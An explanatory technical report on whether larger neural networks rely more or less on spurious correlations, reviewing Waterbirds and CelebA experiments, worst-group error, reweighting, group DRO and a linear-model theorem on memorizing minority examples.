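# Do Larger Neural Networks Rely More or Less on Spurious Correlations?

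## The question, the two standard datasets and the terms

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match the right answers for a set of example images, sentences or other inputs. If most photographs of waterbirds in that set show water, a network can score nearly as well by detecting the water as by detecting the bird. A spurious correlation is a pattern, such as water appearing with waterbirds, that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

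Ordinary datasets contain many such patterns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives several examples. Most "butterfly" images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show flowers. Most images of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it. Networks for recognizing pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

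Researchers disagree about whether larger neural networks rely more or less on spurious correlations, and experiments have found both. The question also matters outside image classification, because a system that learns from reward might come to value something that merely accompanied reward in training.

The difficulty is that a large network can store exceptions. The classic demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which replaced every training image's label with a random one, destroying any relation between image and label. Standard networks with unchanged training settings still fitted the whole set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their error on new images was 90%, the rate for random guessing. In this report, memorizing means fitting an example through details peculiar to it, so that nothing carries over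 to similar examples. Yet the same networks do well on new images when they train on the true labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, so the capacity to memorize does not prevent a network from learning a rule.

Suppose that nearly every waterbird in a training set is on water and a few are in forests. A large enough network could learn what waterbirds look like and memorize the few whose shape is hard to make out. It could also learn that water means waterbird and memorize the ones in forests. Training error is zero in both cases, but the first solution is more likely to classify a new photograph of a duck among trees correctly. Extra capacity makes both solutions possible but does not by itself determine which one training will find.

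In this example the bird is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the right answer. The background is the spurious feature, which goes with the right answer in most of the training data but does not determine it.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the debate relies on two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appears on the matching background. In the test set, half of each kind appears on each background, so there are enough mismatched birds to measure performance on them.

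CelebA contains about 200,000 real photographs of 10,000 celebrities. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the dataset, and a professional company labeled each image for forty attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used it to create a task in which the network must tell whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so each dataset has four.

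| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

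The Waterbirds counts add up to 4,795, but Kirichenko and colleagues attach them to the wrong groups in their text, giving 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The dataset's creators say the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, also treat landbirds as the larger class, by 3.31 to 1, which matches 3,682 landbirds against 1,113 waterbirds. They note that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong and that most papers, including theirs, use the uncorrected version.

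In Waterbirds, the majority groups are the two where the background matches the bird, and the other two are the minority groups. In CelebA, only blond men are rare, so *SAGE* (2026) lists them as the only minority group. They make up 0.9% of the 162,770 training images and 5.7% of those showing blond people.

The two spurious features also differ in how well they predict the label. Background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. In CelebA, about 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time. Gender can help a network on CelebA only in combination with some information about the hair. This difference is a reason to be careful when interpreting a result that appears on one dataset but not the other.

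### Why average accuracy hides the failure

A classifier that uses only the background would have an average accuracy of 95.0% on data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set. It would correctly classify all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, which make up 4,555 of the 4,795 images. Its accuracy would be zero on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

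Milder failures are even harder to spot. Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight in the average, so a model that misclassified 40% of them and nothing else would lose less than half a percentage point. On CelebA, a model that labeled every blond man "not blond" and made no other mistake would have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

For this reason the literature reports worst-group error, the error on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write it as

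$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $w$ is the model, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, and $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expectation is therefore the error rate within a group, and worst-group error is the largest of the four rates. Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error. The background-only classifier has a worst-group error of 100%.

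Real networks show the same gap in a less extreme form. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. What the network used to fit the rare groups' training images did not carry over to new images from those groups.

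The Waterbirds test set balances the backgrounds, so a plain average over it would give the background-only classifier 50% rather than 95%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set when averaging, and others have followed them. Worst-group figures are also noisy, since the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men. In a tuned version of the 2019 experiment, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 0.2 points for the average, so a difference of a few points in worst-group accuracy between two networks on CelebA may be due to chance.

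### Ordinary training and its corrections

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the name for ordinary training. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a smooth measure of how far the model's output is from the right answer. Every example counts once, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence compared with the 3,498 landbirds on land.

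Reweighting changes that by dividing each example's loss by $\hat{p}_g$, the fraction of the training set that belongs to its group:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Each group then contributes the same total weight. In Waterbirds, one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land. Subsampling equalizes the groups by discarding images from the larger ones until all are the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA.

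Both corrections require a record of the spurious feature for every training image, but not for the test images. Without this record, practitioners can still use the labels to balance the classes, such as landbirds and waterbirds. Balancing the classes does not balance the groups within them, so blond women still outnumber blond men sixteen to one.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. An overparameterized network is well above this threshold, so it has many more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

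Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured error on either side of this threshold. They expected a network to need about one parameter per training example to fit its training data, multiplied by the number of classes when there are more than two. For 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units in a network with a single hidden layer, and the threshold did appear there. Error on new digits fell at first as the network grew, rose to a peak near the threshold, and then fell again. This curve is called double descent. Their explanation for the second fall is that larger networks can represent more functions that pass through all the training points, including smoother ones, and common training methods seem to favour the smoother ones.

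Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the threshold as a change in the set of solutions. Below it, no setting of the parameters fits every example. At the threshold a thin set of solutions appears, and above it the solutions typically fill a large connected region. This matters for the forest birds because that region can contain both networks that detect birds and networks that detect water, all with zero training error. Theory cannot yet predict in general which of them a deep network will reach. Research on double descent does not answer this either, because it tracked average error, and mistakes on 1.2% of the data barely change the average.

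Whether a network is overparameterized depends on the training set as much as on the network. By Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it in 2018 had. A ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters, about 4,900 for every training image in Waterbirds. Depending on the training method, a network can have far more parameters than the data require and still not fit every example. When Sagawa and colleagues put a heavy penalty on large parameter values, the same ResNet-50 reached only 97.6% training accuracy on Waterbirds under ERM.

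### Three meanings of "larger"

Much of the dispute comes from running together three different changes, all of which people describe as making a model larger.

One way to make a network larger is to add parameters without changing the training data. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues did this with a ResNet-10, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, increasing its width from 1 to 96 while training on the same CelebA images. Under reweighting, the extra width reduced accuracy on the worst group.

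A pretrained network has already learned from a large general dataset, and fine-tuning trains it further on the task of interest. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned versions of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, with 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet. The largest version has more capacity to memorize birds in forests, and it may also have learned more from the million or so photographs in ImageNet. These two effects could push worst-group error in opposite directions.

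The pretraining data can also grow, or become more varied, while the network stays the same size. The well-known robustness gains of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, involve a change of this kind. Waterbirds also tests something different when a model is used zero-shot, without any training on the dataset, because the model has never encountered the correlation planted in the training images. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this point about multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. All the models in that study still had significant performance gaps on Waterbirds. The paper attributes the gaps to correlations left over from earlier training, but warns that pasted-together pictures could also cause errors by looking unnatural.

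Specialists also mix up these cases. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 experiments as ordinary training of ResNet-18s of increasing width, but the harmful effect of size appeared under reweighting, and the CelebA network was a ResNet-10. The Waterbirds experiment did use a ResNet-18, but it was pretrained and frozen. The researchers varied only the size of a layer of random features on top of it, from 1 to 10,000 features. This changed the model's capacity to memorize while its representation of birds and backgrounds stayed fixed.

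## Widening networks on Waterbirds and CelebA

The best-known evidence that larger networks rely more on spurious correlations comes from the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. A year earlier, three of the four researchers had found that large networks did badly on rare groups unless something stopped them from fitting every training image. If the ability to fit every image caused the problem, adding parameters should make it worse. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by enlarging two models without changing the training data.

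On CelebA, the width of the ResNet-10 set the number of channels in each layer. Widths ranged from 1 to 96, and each version was trained for 50 passes through the data. On Waterbirds, the frozen ResNet-18 turned each picture into a list of numbers $x$. A logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) was then trained on $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $W$ is a random matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W$ produces one random feature, so adding rows, up to a total of 10,000, made the model larger. Both models were trained to minimize the reweighted loss.

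At width 1, the CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. Wide enough networks fitted the training set perfectly, and their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The small number of blond men in the test set cannot explain a rise of about 35 points. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, although its worst-group training error was still 17.7%. Every Waterbirds model with zero training error had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell on both datasets as the models grew.

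### Why the researchers call this memorizing

The overparameterized models had the highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, even though they made no mistakes on these groups in training. The widest networks correctly labeled all 1,387 blond men in the training set but mislabeled most new photographs of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues informally call this "memorizing" the minority examples.

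The large models' failure is more puzzling because the small models classified about three quarters of the worst group's test images correctly. The data must therefore contain a pattern that works for both rare and common groups. A large model could have learned that pattern too and memorized only the exceptions.

A large model could have these error rates without using the background or the person's gender. A rare group might be hard for some other reason, such as wrong labels, or the model might favour the more common class. In slides about the work, Sagawa and colleagues give errors for all four Waterbirds groups, which help to distinguish these explanations. Their network had an average error of 3%. It misclassified 5% of waterbirds on water but 40% of waterbirds on land, and 0.4% of landbirds on land but 21% of landbirds on water. The network made more errors on both kinds of bird when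 the background didn't match, which a bias towards landbirds would not explain. It still classified most mismatched birds correctly, so it relied on the background only partially.

Later researchers looked for memorization inside the network. *FairDropout* (2025) switched off neurons in a network trained on CelebA with ERM. Changing the prediction for a minority example required switching off fewer neurons than for other examples. Switching off the neurons most critical to minority examples also reduced worst-group training accuracy less than switching off those critical to other groups. This is what one would expect if a few neurons stored particular images and did little else. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also reports critical neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut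 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found the same basic pattern outside the original experiments, with models often having perfect training accuracy on minority groups but poor accuracy on new examples from them.

### A simulation with known features

Photographs of blond men differ from photographs of blond women in many ways, so Sagawa and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which the groups differ in only one. Each of its 3,000 training points has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The model does not receive either of them directly. It receives 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 noisy measurements of the spurious attribute:

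$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} I), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1}, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} I)$$

Two quantities control the dataset. The majority fraction $p_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the share of training points where $a$ equals $y$, which the researchers set to 90%. The spurious-core information ratio, $r_{\mathrm{s:c}} = \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} / \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}$, measures how much clearer the spurious signal is than the core signal. They set this ratio to 100, with $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} = 100$ and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} = 1$.

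With these settings, averaging the 100 core measurements leaves so much noise that the best rule based on them is wrong about 16% of the time in every group. Averaging the spurious measurements reveals $a$ almost without error, and $a$ matches the label for 90% of the training points. A rule based on the spurious measurements is therefore right more often in training, but it fails on the whole minority.

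The researchers trained the same kind of random-feature model as on Waterbirds, again with reweighting, and saw the same trend. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 28.5%, in a model too small to fit all the training points. It levelled off at around 55% in very large models, although their average error was lower. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. Since those groups differ only in whether the spurious attribute agrees with the label, the large models must have been using the spurious feature.

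Sagawa and colleagues then changed the data in three ways, and each change could reverse the trend:

- They removed the spurious signal by centering those 100 measurements on zero whatever the value of $a$. An overparameterized model then had the lowest worst-group error.
- They balanced the groups, with $p_{\mathrm{maj}}$ at 50%. Overparameterized models then did better on the worst group than every smaller model.
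- They made the spurious feature noisier while leaving the core feature unchanged. Small models beat large ones only when the information ratio was at least 1, meaning that the spurious signal was at least as clear as the core signal.

Extra size therefore hurt only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was also relatively clear. In small models, a clearer spurious feature barely changed worst-group error, while a larger majority increased it. The researchers suggest that training favors whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. The next section works through this idea, which they also proved in a simplified linear model.

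It is less certain how well the simulation describes photographs. The majority fraction of Waterbirds is 95%, but its information ratio has no obvious value. A bird's shape might also be a reliable clue that takes a more complicated calculation to extract than the background's color. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that large models could then favor the background for a reason their simulation leaves out.

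### Ordinary training was poor at every size

The appendix to the 2020 paper reports a repeat of all three experiments with ERM, which summaries often omit. Average error again fell as the models grew, reaching 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds with 6,000 random features. Worst-group error was high in both small and large models.

| Worst-group test error | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, zero training error | ERM, across sizes |
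|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% |

The experiments therefore found harm from size only under reweighted training. Small models did well on rare groups only because reweighting gave more weight to mistakes on those groups. Large models lost that benefit and did roughly as badly on those groups as ERM models of any size. The experiments don't show that a smaller network would be safer for someone who trains with ERM, as most people do.

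Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) made this point explicitly in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* and reran the 2020 set-up under ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell as they added random features, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. On CelebA, it fell slightly before levelling off. They also varied the depth and width of whole networks with random starting parameters, and found that size neither helped nor hurt the worst group. Pretrained networks gave a more favorable result, which a later section covers.

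Reweighting can stop working in a large model because the model fits every example almost perfectly. Each loss is then close to zero, and multiplying it by a large weight leaves it close to zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem based on this intuition in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting changes the coefficients in that combination but cannot add a direction that ERM lacks. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the labels exactly, so ERM and any reweighting that drives the training error to zero reach the same solution.

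They illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and a method that adjusts the example weights during training all converged on the same parameters. They also proved that the difference between these methods and ERM vanishes in neural networks as the width goes to infinity, if the learning rate is small enough and the example weights settle at values above zero. Real networks have finite width, so the theorem explains the direction of the 2020 results better than their exact magnitude.

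### Strong regularization made worst-group training work

The method with adjustable weights is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in their 2019 paper. It minimizes the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(w) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell\big(w; (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

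Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss after each step, and uses the weights to scale the next update. Ordinary reweighting instead sets its weights once, from the group sizes.

A network that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimizes both this objective and the ERM objective. To prevent a perfect fit, the researchers used regularization, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data. One form was a penalty on large parameter values, set to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which on these two image datasets meant a single pass through the data. They also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence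 follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature, since they often accompany contradictions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
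| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularization alone lowered ERM's accuracy on the rare groups in both image datasets, because a model that cannot fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups and not the small ones. With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group in the Waterbirds training images. Group DRO correctly classified 97.5%, and most of the gain carried over to the test set. On CelebA, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 49 points with the strong penalty, but gave no improvement without strong regularization.

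The paper slightly overstates its results when it reports that group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularization, since its figures show a 17-point gain on Waterbirds. The form of regularization also mattered. Early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI, but penalties did not help at any strength.

Strong regularization also weakened the effect of size in the 2020 experiments, but did not always remove it. With a penalty 1,000 times the usual one, reweighted CelebA networks no longer reached zero training error. The large ones did much better on the worst group than before, though a small network still did best. On Waterbirds and the simulated data, a heavy enough penalty made larger models better than smaller ones. Whether reweighting works therefore depends on how closely training lets the model fit the data, as well as on the number of parameters.

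### Later tests of these results

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, confirmed the need for regularization on four datasets, using pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models. Without early stopping and strong penalties, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 points for group DRO, and only 1.5 points for subsampling the groups, the remedy Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020.

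Long training, like extra width, can erase the benefit of reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA while giving extra weight to the rarer class, blond people. As training went on, worst-group accuracy fell sharply, until it was no better than without the extra weight. They suspect that the network overfitted the blond men, whose images were heavily weighted, and they found that well-timed early stopping seemed to limit the damage. Another remedy is to train as usual and correct the model afterwards. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that, with such a correction, overparameterization can improve both average and worst-case performance.

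The finding that ERM does badly at every size also needs a qualification. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties than the 2019 paper had, and chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. ERM's worst-group accuracy was then 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the tuned 2019 experiments. Choosing settings this way requires group labels for the validation images. When the researchers instead chose by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across their four datasets.

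## Why memorizing the exceptions can be the cheaper solution

A network that can fit every training image may be able to do so in several ways, and training settles on one of them. Sagawa and colleagues suggested that training favors the way that requires memorizing the fewest examples. Their 2020 paper proves a version of this for a linear model in which memorizing is exactly defined and counts against a solution.

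### A linear model with room to memorize

As in their simulation, each training point has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, which agree only in the majority groups. The model now receives one core measurement, one spurious measurement and $N$ inputs of pure noise:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N} I_N\Big)$$

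The model is a logistic regression with one weight for each of the $N+2$ inputs, so raising $N$ makes it larger. The noise inputs contain no information about the label, but with thousands of them, every training point has its own random pattern, which the model can use to identify the point. Dividing the noise variance by $N$ keeps the squared length of each point's noise vector close to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, however many noise inputs there are.

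The earlier simulation gave the model 100 core measurements, each with a variance of 100, so their average has a variance of 1. The linear model receives a single core measurement with a variance of 1. When Sagawa and colleagues compared the two set-ups at matching noise levels, the worst-group errors agreed for overparameterized models. They differed for very small models, because a few random features cannot represent the core signal well, while the linear model always has access to it.

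### What happens after training error reaches zero

When $N$ is much larger than the number of training points, many choices of weights classify every point correctly. The logistic loss determines which of these choices training moves toward.

The margin of a point is $m = y(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the model classifies the point correctly. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once every point is classified correctly, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and only their direction converges.

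Suppose the weights have total length $R$, and let $m_i$ now stand for the margin of point $i$ when the weights are scaled to length 1. If point $i$ has importance $c_i$ in the reweighted loss, then for large $R$ the total loss is close to

$$\sum_i c_i\, e^{-R m_i} = \sum_i e^{-R\,(m_i - \log(c_i)/R)}$$

The points with the smallest margins dominate this sum, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, which gives the maximum-margin classifier. Reweighting shifts each margin by $\log(c_i)/R$. For the largest weight ratio in Waterbirds, 62 to 1, the logarithm is about 4.1, so the shift is 0.41 when $R$ is 10 and 0.004 when $R$ is 1,000. As $R$ grows without bound, reweighting and ERM converge to the same classifier.

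*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) explains that giving an example a weight of three has the same effect as including it three times. The copies lie exactly on top of the original, so they cannot change which boundary is furthest from the nearest points.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction, but much more slowly than the loss falls, so a training run of ordinary length may stop while the group weights still have some influence. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and found that it fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the margin grows.

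Wang and colleagues used that exception to make reweighting work again, replacing the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$. Gradient descent then approaches the direction that minimizes $\sum_i c_i/m_i^{\alpha}$, which still depends on the importance weights. For a problem with unequal classes, they proved that the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on balanced test data, while the error of a suitably weighted version of their loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows. With reweighting, their loss also did better than the standard one on CelebA. Reweighting therefore fails in large networks partly because of the standard loss, not only because of their size.

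### The price of a memorized point

Making the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a fixed length is equivalent to fixing the margin and making the weights as short as possible:

$$\min_w \; \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

A separator is any $w$ that meets these conditions, and training approaches the separator with the smallest norm. Whether the model relies more on the core feature or the spurious feature therefore depends on which one allows a $w$ with a smaller norm.

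The weights on the noise inputs are a combination of the training points' noise vectors, $w_{\mathrm{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$. For large $N$, these vectors are nearly at right angles, so the coefficient $\alpha^{(i)}$ changes the model's score on point $i$ by about $\alpha^{(i)}\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ and barely changes its score on any other training or test point. Sagawa and colleagues define a point as memorized when $|\alpha^{(i)}|$ is above a fixed threshold.

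Suppose the core and spurious features leave a point short of the required margin by an amount $c$. Making up the difference takes a coefficient of size $c/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ on the point's noise vector, which adds about $c^2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ to the squared norm. Because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, memorizing twice as many points adds about twice as much. A weight on the core or spurious feature adds its square to the squared norm only once, no matter how many points it helps to classify.

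Two propositions compare the extremes. Proposition 1 covers models that ignore the core feature. When the spurious feature is clear enough, there is a separator of this kind with

$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|_2^2 \;\leq\; \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority points and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The proof builds one by giving the spurious feature a weight of 1.3125. Every spurious measurement is within 0.2 of its true value, so every majority point has a margin of at least 1.05 and needs no memorizing. A minority point can have a margin as low as −1.575. A correction of 2.61 lifts it above 1, at a cost of about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ per point.

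Proposition 2 covers models that ignore the spurious feature. Every separator of this kind has

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|_2^2 \;\geq\; \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $\gamma_3$ is another constant. With a variance of 1, the core measurement has the wrong sign for 15.9% of the points in every group. No positive weight on the core feature can classify those points correctly, so the model has to memorize them. The cost of the core rule thus grows with the whole dataset, while the cost of the spurious rule grows only with the minority. If the minority is a small enough share, the spurious rule has the smaller norm.

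### Theorem 1

The main theorem turns this comparison into a statement about test error. Its first half concerns large models and assumes that:

- the minority makes up at most 1 in 2,001 training points and contains at least 100 of them
- $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} \geq 1$
- $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} \leq 1/(16 \log 100\, n_{\mathrm{maj}})$, where $n_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the number of majority points
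- $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} \leq n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$

There is then some number $N_0$ such that, for every $N$ above it, the maximum-margin classifier with high probability has

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\mathrm{mm}}) \geq \tfrac{2}{3}$$

This is worse than guessing, and it applies to reweighting and ERM alike, since both lead to the maximum-margin classifier. The second half concerns the smallest model, which has no noise inputs. With a minority of exactly 1 in 2,001, $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} = 1$, $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} = 0$ and a training set that grows without limit, the reweighted model has

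$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\mathrm{rw}}) < \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The small model needs reweighting to succeed. When all four groups have equal weight, the spurious attribute contains no information about the label, so the model relies on the core measurement and misclassifies 15.9% of each group. Under ERM, the same two-input model would treat the spurious attribute as evidence at odds of 2,000 to 1 and, given the distributions above, would misclassify about 99.7% of minority points. This matches the earlier finding that ERM did badly at every size.

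The propositions compare only the two extremes, but the theorem covers every separator, including those that mix the two features. Its proof first shows that the maximum-margin classifier memorizes at most 1 in 200 majority points, because memorizing more would make it longer than the separator in Proposition 1. With so few memorized, the classifier must rely heavily on the spurious feature, because the core feature alone would misclassify too many majority points.

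The theorem requires far more imbalance than real datasets have. It assumes at least 200,000 majority points for 100 minority points, whereas minority groups make up 5% of Waterbirds and blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. The requirement is this strict because the bounds in the proof are loose. The effect can occur with less imbalance, since large models failed in the simulation with a 10% minority. The theorem also gives no value for $N_0$, so it cannot be used to predict the size at which a given model would start to fail.

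### A worked count

The following example is not part of the theorem. It assumes 3,000 training points, a spurious feature with almost no noise and a core feature with a variance of 1. A model that uses the spurious rule has to memorize the whole minority, while one that uses the core rule has to memorize the 15.9% of points whose core measurement has the wrong sign.

| Training set | Minority points | To memorize under the spurious rule | To memorize under the core rule |
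|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 points, 10% minority | 300 | 300 | about 476 |
| 3,000 points, balanced groups | 1,500 | 1,500 | about 476 |
| 600 points, after subsampling | 300 | 300 | about 95 |

With a 10% minority, the spurious rule leaves fewer points to memorize than the core rule. Balancing the groups reverses the order, as it did in the simulation. The two rules leave the same number when the minority is 15.9% of the data. A noisier core feature would raise that percentage, because the core rule would then leave more points to memorize.

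Counting points is crude, since a point that narrowly misses the margin needs a smaller correction than one far on the wrong side. Summing the squared corrections ranks the rules the same way. On the original 3,000 points, the smallest sum, in units of $1/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, is about 1,080 for a spurious rule and about 1,390 for a core rule. After subsampling, it is about 600 for a spurious rule and about 280 for a core rule.

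### Subsampling changes the price and reweighting does not

The last row of the table suggests subsampling as a remedy. Subsampling removes majority points, which the spurious rule fits without memorization but a model using the core rule has to partly memorize. After subsampling, a model using the spurious rule still has to memorize 300 points, while one using the core rule has to memorize 95 instead of 476. Reweighting keeps every point, so it changes neither count.

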